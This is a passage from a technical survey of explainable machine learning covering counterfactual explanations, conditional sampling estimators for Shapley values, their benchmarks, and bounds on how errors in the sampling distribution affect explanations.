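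How the alternatives were weighted affected the results more than the scope did. With independent draws, the probability of reaching a high predicted income was 7.6% when only education could change and 8.9% when everything could. When the draws had to stay close to the actual background, these figures fell to 3.2% and 5.1%. Data do not determine how close the alternatives should be, so de Aguas and Jullum recommend reporting results for several settings.

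Backtracking suits diagnosis, where someone asks how things would have had to be different. It is riskier as advice, because borrowing 6 to raise savings to 18 will not give an applicant an income of 70. Some researchers still use it for recourse. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proposes a method called BRACE for this purpose, partly because interventional recourse usually takes a lot of computation. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) looks for small changes in the background variables that would produce the supposed fact. De Aguas and Jullum count such an explanation as recourse only if people can change the variables involved and the change would be effective.

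### Sampling people who share the fixed features

Many applications have no causal model, but an analyst can still divide the variables into those a person can change and those that must stay fixed, then sample the changeable ones conditional on the fixed ones. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) does this with a chain of decision trees.

Suppose age is fixed, while the number of loans and income can change. The distribution that the method needs splits into two parts:

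$$p(\text{loans}, \text{income} \mid \text{age}) = p(\text{loans} \mid \text{age}) \times p(\text{income} \mid \text{loans}, \text{age}).$$

In MCCE, one tree predicts the number of loans from age, and another predicts income from age and the number of loans. To explain a decision about a 40-year-old, MCCE creates a large table in which every row has the age 40. For each row, it follows the loans tree to a leaf and copies the number of loans from a random training case in that leaf. It then uses this number and the age to find a leaf in the income tree, and copies an income from there. If there are more variables, each new tree uses all the values already drawn.

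The method then removes the rows of the table that do not get the desired decision, keeps the remaining rows that change the fewest variables, and returns the one closest to the original case. The trees never use the decision model, so MCCE can explain any model and reuse the same trees for every applicant.

Redelmeier and colleagues compared MCCE with other methods on 1,000 people from a census dataset, with age and sex fixed and 50,000 draws per person. The table gives averages for some of the methods. Distance to the data is the average distance to the five nearest training cases.

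| Method | Variables changed | Total change | Distance to the data | Fixed variables changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 6.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 48% |
| Growing Spheres, a search outwards from the case | 5.50 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0 | 100% |
| DiCE, a search for diverse alternatives | 1.56 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 100% |
| C-CHVAE, a variational autoencoder | 8.74 | 3.21 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 100% |
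| Real cases with MCCE's filter | 3.42 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0 | 100% |
| MCCE | 2.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 | 100% |

MCCE always produced the desired decision without changing age or sex, and it changed few variables, but its results were not the most typical of the data. Applying the same filter to real cases gave alternatives closer to the training data, both here and on a credit dataset, where the distances were 0.07 for real cases and 0.12 for MCCE. One likely reason is that the filter selects only on the decision and closeness to the original case, so with 50,000 draws it can pick a combination that the trees produce very rarely.

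The benchmark averages also don't show some strange results. For one person in the census data, two of the other methods returned negative capital losses, and another nearly doubled the person's age.

*CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) replaces the chain of trees with an adversarial random forest, which learns to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. The first synthetic records come from the product of marginals, so the forest has to find the dependencies that separate real data from them. New synthetic records are then drawn from within the forest's leaves, and the process repeats until the forest can no longer distinguish them from real ones. By then, the variables are roughly independent within each leaf. To sample conditionally, the method chooses among leaves that match the fixed values and draws the remaining variables there. It can also condition on the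 desired prediction, which wastes fewer draws than discarding unsuccessful rows, as MCCE does. Alternatively, a search can use the forest only to score the plausibility of its candidates.

Both methods depend on an accurate estimate of the conditional distribution, and neither preserves an individual's personal terms. In the loan example, they might return someone of the same age with an income of 65.6 and savings of 19.7. Such people exist and the lender approves them, but if our applicant's income rose to 65.6, the applicant's savings would not be 19.7.

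### Requiring a minimum density

A density threshold can also exclude unrealistic alternatives. In the loan example, the smallest total change is to raise savings to 27.5 and leave income at 50. That implies a personal term of 12.5, more than four standard deviations above the average if the standard deviation is 3. Limiting the personal term to two standard deviations gives an income of 58.1 and savings of 23.4 instead. This pair is more typical, but a raise alone still would not produce it for this applicant.

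A threshold on the overall density $p(x)$ can fail when most of the data belong to the class that the person wants to leave. For two classes,

$$p(x) = P(\text{target})\,p(x \mid \text{target}) + P(\text{other})\,p(x \mid \text{other}).$$

If 95% of applicants default, an alternative can have a high overall density because it closely resembles defaulters, even if the model classifies it as a good risk only because of a quirk. This is why the threshold in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* applies to $p(x \mid \text{target})$, as it does in earlier work. The final step of Shao and Kersting's method raises the overall density instead. Nothing in that step stops the input from moving back towards its original class, although they report a high success rate.

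Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, developed an efficient version of the constraint. They estimate the density of the target class with a mixture of Gaussians. A threshold on the whole mixture makes the search difficult, so they apply the threshold to one Gaussian at a time. This restricts each search to an ellipsoid, which makes it much easier for many common models. They then keep the closest solution from all the searches. In their experiments, the threshold was the median density of the target class's training cases.

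Realistic alternatives were often much further away. The median distance rose from 1.80 to 4.06 for a softmax regression that classified irises, and from 0.01 to 22.27 for a decision tree that classified breast tumours. A tiny change could flip the tree's decision, but the nearest typical case of the other class was very different.

The density constraint can also make explanations more robust. Models often make different predictions in sparse regions, so an alternative that works for one may fail for another. The density-guided method trains a classifier with an additional class for random noise. The difference between the classifier's scores for the target class and for noise estimates the log density of the target class, up to a constant. On census data, the method's alternatives worked on seven models 90% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the best competing method. Without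 the density term, the average was 82%. On a dataset of home-equity loans, a competing method did slightly better, with 76.5% compared with 75.7%.

A density threshold can exclude rare but legitimate alternatives, as with the stopped cars. Some groups have few records in historical data, so the paper recommends reporting results separately for unusual cases and relevant subgroups.

### Realistic alternatives that misrepresent the model

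A stronger density constraint can reduce the model's influence on the explanation. Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier never makes mistakes, the closest member of the target class in a sufficiently dense region is the same whether or not the search checks the classifier's output. The result also holds for a single case if the classifier correctly labels both the case and that closest member.

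Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. For irises, the median distances were 1.80 for the softmax regression and 1.19 for the decision tree without the density constraint, and 4.06 for both with it. On images of handwritten digits, the unconstrained alternatives mostly still looked like the original digit, although the classifier assigned them a new label. The constrained ones looked like real examples of the new digit and were nearly identical for the two models. They represented the digits better but hid how easily each classifier could be fooled.

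Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, search for counterfactuals without using the original model. They retrain the model many times on resampled data, record how strongly the retrained versions agree about each training case, and fit a density conditional on that agreement. They then look for a nearby input with high density at a high level of agreement, but acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees the desired prediction. This approach makes sense for advice that should still hold after the next retraining, but less so for finding a fault in the current model.

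In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make the general objection that when a separate generative model is used to make explanations realistic, an explanation can look convincing even if the classifier has learned nothing realistic about the target class. Their method, ECCCo, derives its constraint from the classifier instead. It uses the classifier's scores to define an energy for each input, which is low where the classifier strongly associates the input with the target class, and it searches for alternatives with low energy and low predictive uncertainty. These alternatives are only as realistic as what the classifier has learned about the class.

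Altmeyer and colleagues measure faithfulness by generating inputs that are typical of the target class according to the classifier, then calculating how far each counterfactual is from them. They report that ECCCo can combine faithfulness with plausibility, and that it can match the best existing methods without a separate model of the data. ECCCo has an advantage on the faithfulness measure because it optimises something close to it. It needs access to the classifier's gradients, which an outside auditor may not have.

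## How well can the conditional distribution be estimated?

Conditional sampling needs records that match the case in question on the fixed variables, and these quickly become scarce as more variables are fixed. Suppose a dataset has 30,000 records, and each fixed variable independently matches a fifth of them. About ten records then match on five variables, and usually none match on seven. Shapley values also need an estimate for every set of variables that the method holds fixed. Leaving out the empty set and the full set, $M$ variables have $2^M - 2$ such sets, which is 254 for 8 variables and 16,382 for 14. The average-change score needs only one conditional distribution per variable, but each one fixes all the other variables, which is when matching records are scarcest.

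Chen and colleagues point out that averaging the output over exactly matching records converges to the right answer as the number of records grows. But a small number of matches can miss relevant values, just as marginal sampling can. If 20 records match and a value has a conditional probability of 0.1, the chance that none of them contains it is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. It takes 29 matching records to bring that chance below 5%.

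In the braking example, 1,000 recorded moments include about 20 with a lit warning, and some of those will almost certainly have a stopped car. But if the analyst also conditions on rain, which falls in a tenth of all moments, only about two moments remain, and there is a one-in-four chance that neither has a stopped car. Drawing more samples would not help, because every draw would come from the same two moments.

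One remedy is to condition on fewer variables. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes software for "relative feature importance", in which the analyst chooses the conditioning variables. Choosing all the other variables gives the conditional score, and choosing none gives the marginal one. Leaving out rain would bring back the 20 moments, but this is harmless only if rain adds little information about traffic once the warning is known. The alternative is an estimator that also learns from cases that do not match exactly.

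### Estimators that produce replacement values

The simplest estimator draws from the nearest neighbours. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tests a version that gives each training record a weight that falls with its distance from the case, measured only on the fixed variables. The method keeps the records with the largest weights until they make up a set share of the total weight, such as 95%. It uses few records if the weights fall steeply with distance, but the more slowly they fall, the more dissimilar records it includes, and in the extreme it becomes marginal sampling.

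Outlying values cause a problem that Sundararajan and Najmi met in their diabetes example. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) considers three independent standard normal variables and a case with the values 3, −3 and 10. The model ignores the third variable, but that variable gets as much credit as the other two because no other record has a value near 10.

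A Gaussian model uses all the records at once. It needs only the means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the data, and a formula then gives every conditional distribution. For fixed values $x_S$, the remaining variables are Gaussian with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{rest},\text{rest}} - \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S,\text{rest}}.$$

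The covariance does not depend on the values in $x_S$, so the model assumes the same spread in every context. If an analyst codes the warning as 0 or 1 and fits this model to the braking data, the estimated distribution of speed given a lit warning has a mean of 15 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4.6. The mean is correct, but half the cars are stopped and the rest travel at about 30, so hardly any car moves at 15. The model conditions on the right variable but cannot represent these two separate groups, so it gives speeds below 1 metre per second a probability of about 0.1% instead of 50%.

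A Gaussian copula drops the assumption that each variable is normally distributed. It converts each variable's values to the normal scale according to their rank, applies the Gaussian formulas there, and converts the draws back, so each variable keeps the range and shape it has in the data. The copula still assumes Gaussian dependence between variables, so it understates how often extreme values occur together. Other parametric estimators assume different families, such as the Burr distribution, which allows skewed variables with heavy tails.

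Conditional inference trees make no such assumption. For each set of fixed variables, the algorithm builds a tree, using significance tests to choose which fixed variable to split the records on until no worthwhile split remains. To explain a case, it finds the matching leaf and draws training records from it. Each tree predicts all the replaced variables together, so each draw copies them from one real record, whereas each of MCCE's trees predicts only one variable. But a leaf with 20 records can miss a relevant value, and a leaf with many records may mix different contexts. The number of trees also doubles with each added variable.

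An adversarial random forest, the estimator behind CountARFactuals, needs to be fitted only once. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off over leaf size in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*. If the leaves are very small, the sampled values barely vary, so a test may overlook an important variable. Large leaves make the forest miss some of the dependence between variables, and the test may then declare too many of them important.

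A variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning, or VAEAC, can also condition on any set of variables with one model. During training, it hides random sets of variables and learns to reconstruct them from the others. It accepts both categories and numbers. Like other autoencoders, it can blur small modes, and it can take a long time to train. Olsen and colleagues used 200 passes through the data in their simulations and 40,000 for a dataset with eight measurements per abalone.

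### Estimating the average output directly

Shapley values need only the average output for each set, not the samples behind it. That average is also the prediction with the smallest mean squared error:

$$v(S) = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

An analyst can therefore skip sampling and train a regression to predict the model's output from the fixed variables. The analyst can fit a separate regression for each set of fixed variables, or a single "surrogate" regression on a table that repeats every record once per set, with the other variables blanked out and indicators marking the blanks. For 1,000 records, this table has 254,000 rows if there are 8 variables and 65.5 million if there are 16.

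Regression produces no replacement values to show a user. In the braking example, a regression on the warning alone would return 0.5 when the warning is lit. That is the correct average, but a user cannot tell from it that the automated car brakes when the car ahead is stopped. An analyst also cannot use it to compute the correlation score or to check whether the alternatives being averaged are possible.

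Outlying values are also a problem. In the example with a value of 10, *Threading the Needle* reports that regression failed to reach the correct attributions even with 100,000 or more data points. The paper recommends sampling from an estimated distribution when the variables are continuous and sparsity may matter.

### Tests with known answers

Olsen and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated data for which they could compute the true Shapley values. Each dataset had eight Gaussian variables, with a correlation of $\rho^{|i-j|}$ between variables $i$ and $j$, where $\rho$ was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The formulas for the outcome ranged from linear ones to sums of cosines with nonlinear interactions. They trained models on 1,000 cases and explained 250 others. They measured error as the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true Shapley values.

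When the variables were independent, marginal sampling and conditional trees were among the most accurate methods in several experiments. When the variables were correlated, the Gaussian and related parametric methods were usually the most accurate, generally followed by trees and VAEAC at low and moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, marginal sampling was often the least accurate method, and separate regressions improved relative to the others. This was especially true of projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the variables.

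Gaussian data favour a Gaussian estimator, so the researchers repeated the experiments with Burr-distributed data. The estimator that assumed a Burr distribution was then the most accurate, VAEAC generally came second, and the Gaussian method did worse. The number of training cases had little effect on the ranking, except that marginal sampling did relatively better with only 100 cases, which are too few to estimate well how the variables depend on each other, and relatively worse with 5,000 or more.

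*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* adds TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, to the most demanding of these simulations. TabPFN takes a training table and new cases and returns predictions without further training, which makes it practical to run a separate regression for every set.

TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. It also beat trees and VAEAC at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, though not at 0. The parametric methods were more accurate than TabPFN on Gaussian data, but their accuracy fell notably on Burr-distributed data. A single pass through the network was about as accurate as the default average of eight passes, and it cut the prediction time from 134 seconds to 18.

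TabPFN worked less well as a single surrogate. It performed poorly when it had to treat the variables outside each set as missing, probably because its synthetic training tables seldom had whole columns missing. Including examples with the same columns blanked out improved the results considerably.

The estimators also differ in when they use computing time. The table gives processor times from Olsen and colleagues for one nonlinear simulation with $\rho = 0.5$.

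| Estimator | Training | Explaining 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | under 0.1 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Conditional trees | 3 seconds | 14 minutes |
| VAEAC | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Separate linear regressions | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.7 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
| One surrogate neural network | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |

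A sampling method such as the Gaussian one runs the model almost 16 million times to make 250 draws for each of 254 sets and 250 cases. Those runs took about 35 minutes for this model but would take about 3 seconds for a linear one. Regression needs only one model output per training record. However, an analyst has to fit new regressions for each model, but can reuse the samples for any model of the same data.

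### Tests on real data

On real data, nobody knows the true conditional averages. Olsen and colleagues therefore compared each estimated average $\hat v$ with the model's actual output, using a measure from Frye and colleagues' earlier work that relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v - \hat v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \hat v)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f - v)^2\big].$$

The last term is the same for every estimator, so a lower value of the middle term means a more accurate estimate. The table gives the middle term for selected methods. The TabPFN results come from *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*.

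| Estimator | Abalone, smooth model | Diabetes, linear model | Wine, random forest | Census income, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
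| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate TabPFN regressions | 1.137 | 0.125 | 0.145 | 0.029 |

TabPFN did best on the abalone and diabetes data, although its lead on the diabetes data was tiny. Tree-based regressions did much better than TabPFN on the wine data. There, the default version of TabPFN scored no better than marginal sampling, and its score was about twice that of the random forests (lower is better). A version also trained on real tables scored 0.129. All the scores include the same unknown minimum, so the true errors of TabPFN and the random forests differ by more than a factor of two. On the census data the gap was small, and TabPFN took about three days on a graphics card, compared with 35 days of processor time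 for the boosted trees.

The results support choosing a regression that resembles the model. A random forest's output changes in steps, which other tree-based methods can follow more easily than smooth methods can. The results also show that assuming the wrong distribution can give poor estimates. The Burr estimator scored 5.640 on the abalone data, far worse than the Gaussian estimator, and 0.202 on the wine data, worse than marginal sampling.

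Olsen and colleagues recommend marginal sampling when the variables are almost independent, and a parametric method when its assumptions are nearly correct. Otherwise they suggest trees, VAEAC or separate regressions similar in form to the model. Regression suits applications that need immediate explanations. With many variables, separate regressions become infeasible, and the options are VAEAC, a surrogate, or explaining groups of variables. Their comparisons used at most 14 variables, and they tuned only the regression methods, which gave those methods an advantage.

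### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Even a suitable estimator gives different scores on different samples. Burk and colleagues left confidence intervals for Shapley-based importance out of their software because it was unclear how often the available intervals contain the true value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops intervals for a global score, which measures how much knowing a variable reduces the squared gap between the model's output and its conditional average.

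The method fits a Gaussian copula to part of the data, calculates each remaining record's contribution to the score, and rotates the parts until it has covered every record. The average contribution is the estimate, and the spread of the contributions gives the standard error. Random error in the conditional average would inflate the squared gap, so the method splits the draws into two halves and multiplies the two gaps:

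$$\big(f(x) - \hat v_a(x)\big)\big(f(x) - \hat v_b(x)\big).$$

The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

In simulations with 500 records and five independent variables, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two of the variables had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73% and 68%. The rates were 80% and 88% when the two variables were most strongly dependent at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot represent.

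More data made the intervals for the highly correlated variables less reliable. In a separate run at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for one of these variables fell from 76% with 500 records to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The calculated standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual spread of the estimates fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. The estimates were right on average, but the intervals were far too narrow.

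A large gap between the calculated standard error and the actual spread is therefore a warning sign. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends scoring the correlated variables as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data. The intervals apply to importance across a whole dataset, so they do not give a margin of error for the explanation of a single case.

### Checking an estimate without knowing the truth

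The squared-error measure used on the real datasets can rank estimators, but its minimum is unknown, so it cannot show whether the best one is good enough. It also measures errors in the average outputs rather than in the Shapley values, where errors for different sets may cancel. In the simulations, though, it ranked the methods much as the true errors did. Another weakness is that an estimator can get the average right while sampling the wrong values. For example, if a model's output were proportional to the other car's speed, the Gaussian centred on 15 metres per second would give the correct average output for a lit warning, although it would rarely draw a speed that actually occurs.

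Other checks assess the whole distribution. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) uses several, including the average log-likelihood of new data, which is highest in expectation for the true distribution. But an estimator can score well on average and still fail in a rare context. For example, if an estimator of whether the car ahead is stopped ignored the warning, its log-likelihood would average only 0.04 below that of the correct conditional distribution over all moments, but 1.57 below when the warning is lit.

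Another common check is to find where each new value falls in its estimated distribution. If the estimates are correct, a tenth of the values fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, and so on. Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021) prove that an estimator can pass this check while ignoring some or all of the context, in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*. For example, the marginal distribution of speeds passes because it is correct across all moments taken together.

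Their alternative, the local coverage test, repeats the check for each context. For a level such as 5%, it marks every new record whose value falls in the lowest 5% of its estimated distribution. It then trains a regression to predict the marks from the context. If the estimate is correct, the predicted share of marked records is 5% in every context. To judge whether a deviation could be due to chance, the test repeats the calculation with random numbers in place of the records' positions in their distributions.

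In the braking example, the test would show that the marginal distribution is a poor estimate of the conditional one, because about 52% of the speeds recorded with a lit warning fall in the lowest 5% of the marginal distribution. The regression also indicates how an estimate is wrong, such as whether its values are too high or too narrowly spread. But the regression has to be fitted to new records in or near the context, so the test is least able to detect errors where matching records are scarcest.

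## How much does an explanation change when the sampling distribution is wrong?

A sampling distribution is misspecified when it differs from the one the analyst intended. The effect on the explanation depends on the size of the difference, the model and the score, so a poor estimate of the distribution does not always lead to a poor explanation.

### From a wrong distribution to a wrong score

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. For discrete distributions $p$ and $q$, it equals the sum of $p(x) - q(x)$ over the values $x$ that are more probable under $p$.

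Suppose an analyst intends to sample from $p$ but actually samples from $q$, and the model's output always lies between 0 and 1. The error in the average output is then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f] = \sum_x f(x)\,\big(p(x) - q(x)\big) \;\le \sum_{x:\,p(x) > q(x)} \big(p(x) - q(x)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

The first sum is largest when the output is 1 wherever $p(x)$ exceeds $q(x)$ and 0 everywhere else. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the same bound in the other direction. The average-change score also has this bound, because it only subtracts the actual output, which does not depend on the sampling distribution. If a model's outputs have a different range, the bound is the distance multiplied by the width of that range.

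In the braking example, suppose an analyst wants the conditional distribution of the other car's speed but uses the marginal one. The probability of a stopped car falls from 0.5 to 0.011, and the rest of the distribution keeps its shape, so the total variation distance is 0.489. The average-change score also falls by 0.489. The error is as large as the bound allows because the automated car brakes only when the other car is stopped, which is the one value that is too rare under the marginal distribution.

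Errors are usually smaller than the bound. For a yes-or-no output, the error is the difference in the probability of a "yes", whereas the total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, including events that don't affect the output. For example, the Gaussian conditional estimate with a mean of 15 metres per second has a total variation distance of about 0.94 from the true distribution, but the error in the score is 0.499.

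The bound extends to Shapley values. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the intended and actual distributions over all the sets $S$ that the method holds fixed. Each average $v(S)$ can be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so each difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ can be wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$. A Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences, with weights that add up to 1, so it can be wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$. Two Shapley values could shift by that much in opposite directions, so ranking them by size gives the correct order if the gap between them exceeds $4\varepsilon$.

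If the ranking takes the signs into account, a gap of $2\varepsilon$ is enough. The difference between two Shapley values simplifies to

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big),$$

which is again a weighted average of differences between two averages.

These conditions are demanding, because even if no distance exceeds 0.05, a ranking by size is guaranteed only for gaps above 0.2, which is large for a model with outputs between 0 and 1. Using a separate distance for each set gives a tighter bound. In the braking example, the distance between the marginal and the conditional is 0.489 when the method holds the warning fixed, 0.010 when it holds the speed fixed, and zero otherwise. The Shapley value of the speed gives each of these sets a weight of one half, so it can change by at most 0.249.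 It changes by 0.245, from −0.255 to −0.010, while the general bound of $2\varepsilon$ would allow a change of 0.978.

A Shapley value combines averages for many sets of fixed variables, so an error that affects only a few sets has less effect on it. The average with every variable except $x_i$ held fixed has a weight of $1/d$ in the Shapley value of $x_i$, where $d$ is the number of variables. With eight variables, an error in that average affects the Shapley value one eighth as much as it affects the average-change score. But the averages for the other sets can also have errors.

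Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because that would require knowing the correct distribution. Log-likelihoods give a partial indication, because by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the estimate's expected shortfall in log-likelihood. The estimator that ignored the traffic-jam warning has an average shortfall of 0.04, so its average distance is at most 0.14, but its distance is 0.489 when the warning is lit.

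### Wrong weights and missing values

How often a value occurs can affect the correlation score much less than the average-change score. Suppose the warning stays lit and the analyst records only whether the car ahead is stopped (1) or moving (0). The automated car brakes exactly when the car ahead is stopped, so the variable and the output are always equal. Their correlation is 1 under any distribution that produces both values, and it is undefined if one value never appears.

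If the analyst records the speed in metres per second, the correlation does depend on the probability $r$ of a stopped car. With a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4 for moving cars, it is

$$\rho = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{4^2}{30^2\, r}}}.$$

| Probability of a stopped car | Average-change score | Correlation, stopped or moving | Correlation, speed | Chance that 50 draws contain no stopped car |
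|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | −0.98 | below one in a trillion |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.5% |
| 1.1% | 0.011 | 1 | −0.62 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 | −0.23 | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 100% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the average-change score falls by a factor of 500, while the correlation with speed falls by a factor of about 4. If the samples leave out stopped cars, the average-change score is 0 and the correlation is undefined. Only the undefined correlation alerts the analyst to the problem.

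This stability is a limitation, because a correlation of 1 does not show whether the car ahead is stopped in half of such moments or in one in a thousand. The stability also depends on redrawing only one variable. If the warning varies too, as in Quillien and Lucas's version of the score, the dependence between the variables affects the result. Drawing both variables together from the recorded moments gives a correlation of 0.95 between a stopped car and braking. Drawing them separately gives 0.14, because most stopped cars then appear without a lit warning. The stopped car ranks above the warning in both cases, since the warning's correlations with braking are 0.70 and 0.10 respectively.

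Wrong weights can even reverse the sign of a correlation. For example, an alarm that sounds at both very low and very high temperatures correlates negatively with temperature if most of the sampled extremes are cold, and positively if most are hot.

### A test on automated driving

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests a correlation-based method in simulated traffic. The system, CEMA, explains why an automated car took an action. It rewinds the scene to a point before the action and simulates many ways the traffic could have continued. It then fits a logistic regression that uses what the other vehicles do to predict whether the car takes the action, and ranks the causes by their regression weights.

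In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car and slows down to turn right, and the automated car changes lanes. CEMA identified the other vehicle's slowing down as a cause, which agrees with an expert explanation. It still found the most important causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles to 20, which produced 180 possible causes, most of them irrelevant.

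To test the effect of sample size, the researchers ran CEMA with between 5 and 100 simulations, 50 times at each size. It identified the causes correctly even with few simulations, and more simulations made the results clearer.

They also varied the sampling distribution. The car's planner assigns a probability $\theta_i$ to each of the $d$ goals or trajectories that it considers possible for another vehicle. CEMA replaces this with

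$$\frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha},$$

which moves all the probabilities towards equality as $\alpha$ increases. Suppose the planner considers three trajectories and is certain of the first. With CEMA's usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, the probabilities become about 85%, 8% and 8%. At the largest value tested, 31.62, they are 34%, 33% and 33%, a total variation distance of 0.66 from the planner's prediction.

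Across 21 values of $\alpha$, with 50 simulations for each, the weights of the causes fluctuated around the same levels, and the other three scenarios showed similar patterns. The explanations were therefore robust to large errors in the probabilities. But the test did not cover missing values, since the formula only redistributes probability among options already on the planner's list. If that list does not include the possibility that a vehicle stops, no value of $\alpha$ will add it. Gyevnar and colleagues assume that the simulation model gives some probability to the alternatives that matter.

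### Changes to the input or the model

An explanation can also change because the input or the model changes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) bound both effects in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They assume that moving the input by one unit changes the model's output by at most $L$, and that the output lies between $-B$ and $B$. For conditional sampling, they also assume that moving the fixed values by one unit changes the conditional distribution by a total variation distance of at most $M$.

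Under marginal sampling, the average output for any set of fixed variables changes by at most $L$ per unit change in their values. Under conditional sampling, the limit rises to $L + 2BM$, because changing the fixed values also changes the distribution of the replacement values. The extra term is the total variation bound above multiplied by the output's range of $2B$.

For two standardised Gaussian variables with a positive correlation $\rho$, the formula for $M$ reduces to $\sqrt{\rho / (2(1 - \rho^2))}$. If $L$ and $B$ are both 1, the limit for conditional sampling is about 2.2 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.1 at 0.9 and 11 at 0.99, compared with 1 for marginal sampling.

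Greater sensitivity to the input can be justified. In the braking example, lighting the warning raises the average output over the sampled speeds from 0 to 0.5 under conditional sampling, but only to 0.011 under marginal sampling. The larger change reflects real information about the traffic.

The comparison reverses when the model changes, because the explanation can then change more under marginal sampling. Under conditional sampling, it can change only as far as the two models differ on inputs that occur in the data, while marginal sampling also includes their differences on unrealistic inputs. Suppose two models with outputs between 0 and 1 agree on every realistic input, but 40% of the composite inputs for some set of fixed variables are unrealistic. Under marginal sampling, the models' average outputs for that set can differ by as much as 0.4.

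Experiments with logistic regressions on synthetic data supported both results. On wine-quality data, neural networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights gave more stable explanations when the input changed slightly, under both marginal and conditional sampling. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on the model's worst behaviour anywhere, so they are often far larger than the changes that occur.

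Their theorems assume that the explanation uses the exact marginal or conditional distribution. An appendix accounts for a limited number of draws, but accounting for errors in the distribution itself requires the derivation given earlier.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, also study changes to the model. They measure the difference between two models by the root-mean-square difference between their outputs on the data, and compare two sets of explanations in a similar way. The explanations never differ by more than the models do if they use conditional Shapley values, but there may be no such limit for marginal Shapley values.

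In one of their examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical measurements of the same quantity, $x_3$ is independent of them, and the model is

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1 + \alpha)\,x_1 + (1 - \alpha)\,x_2 + x_3.$$

For any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, these models give nearly the same output on the data, and their conditional attributions are approximately $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Their marginal attributions are $(1 + \alpha)x_1$, $(1 - \alpha)x_2$ and $x_3$. When all three variables equal 1, the marginal attributions are 1, 1 and 1 if $\alpha = 0$, but 2, 0 and 1 if $\alpha = 1$.

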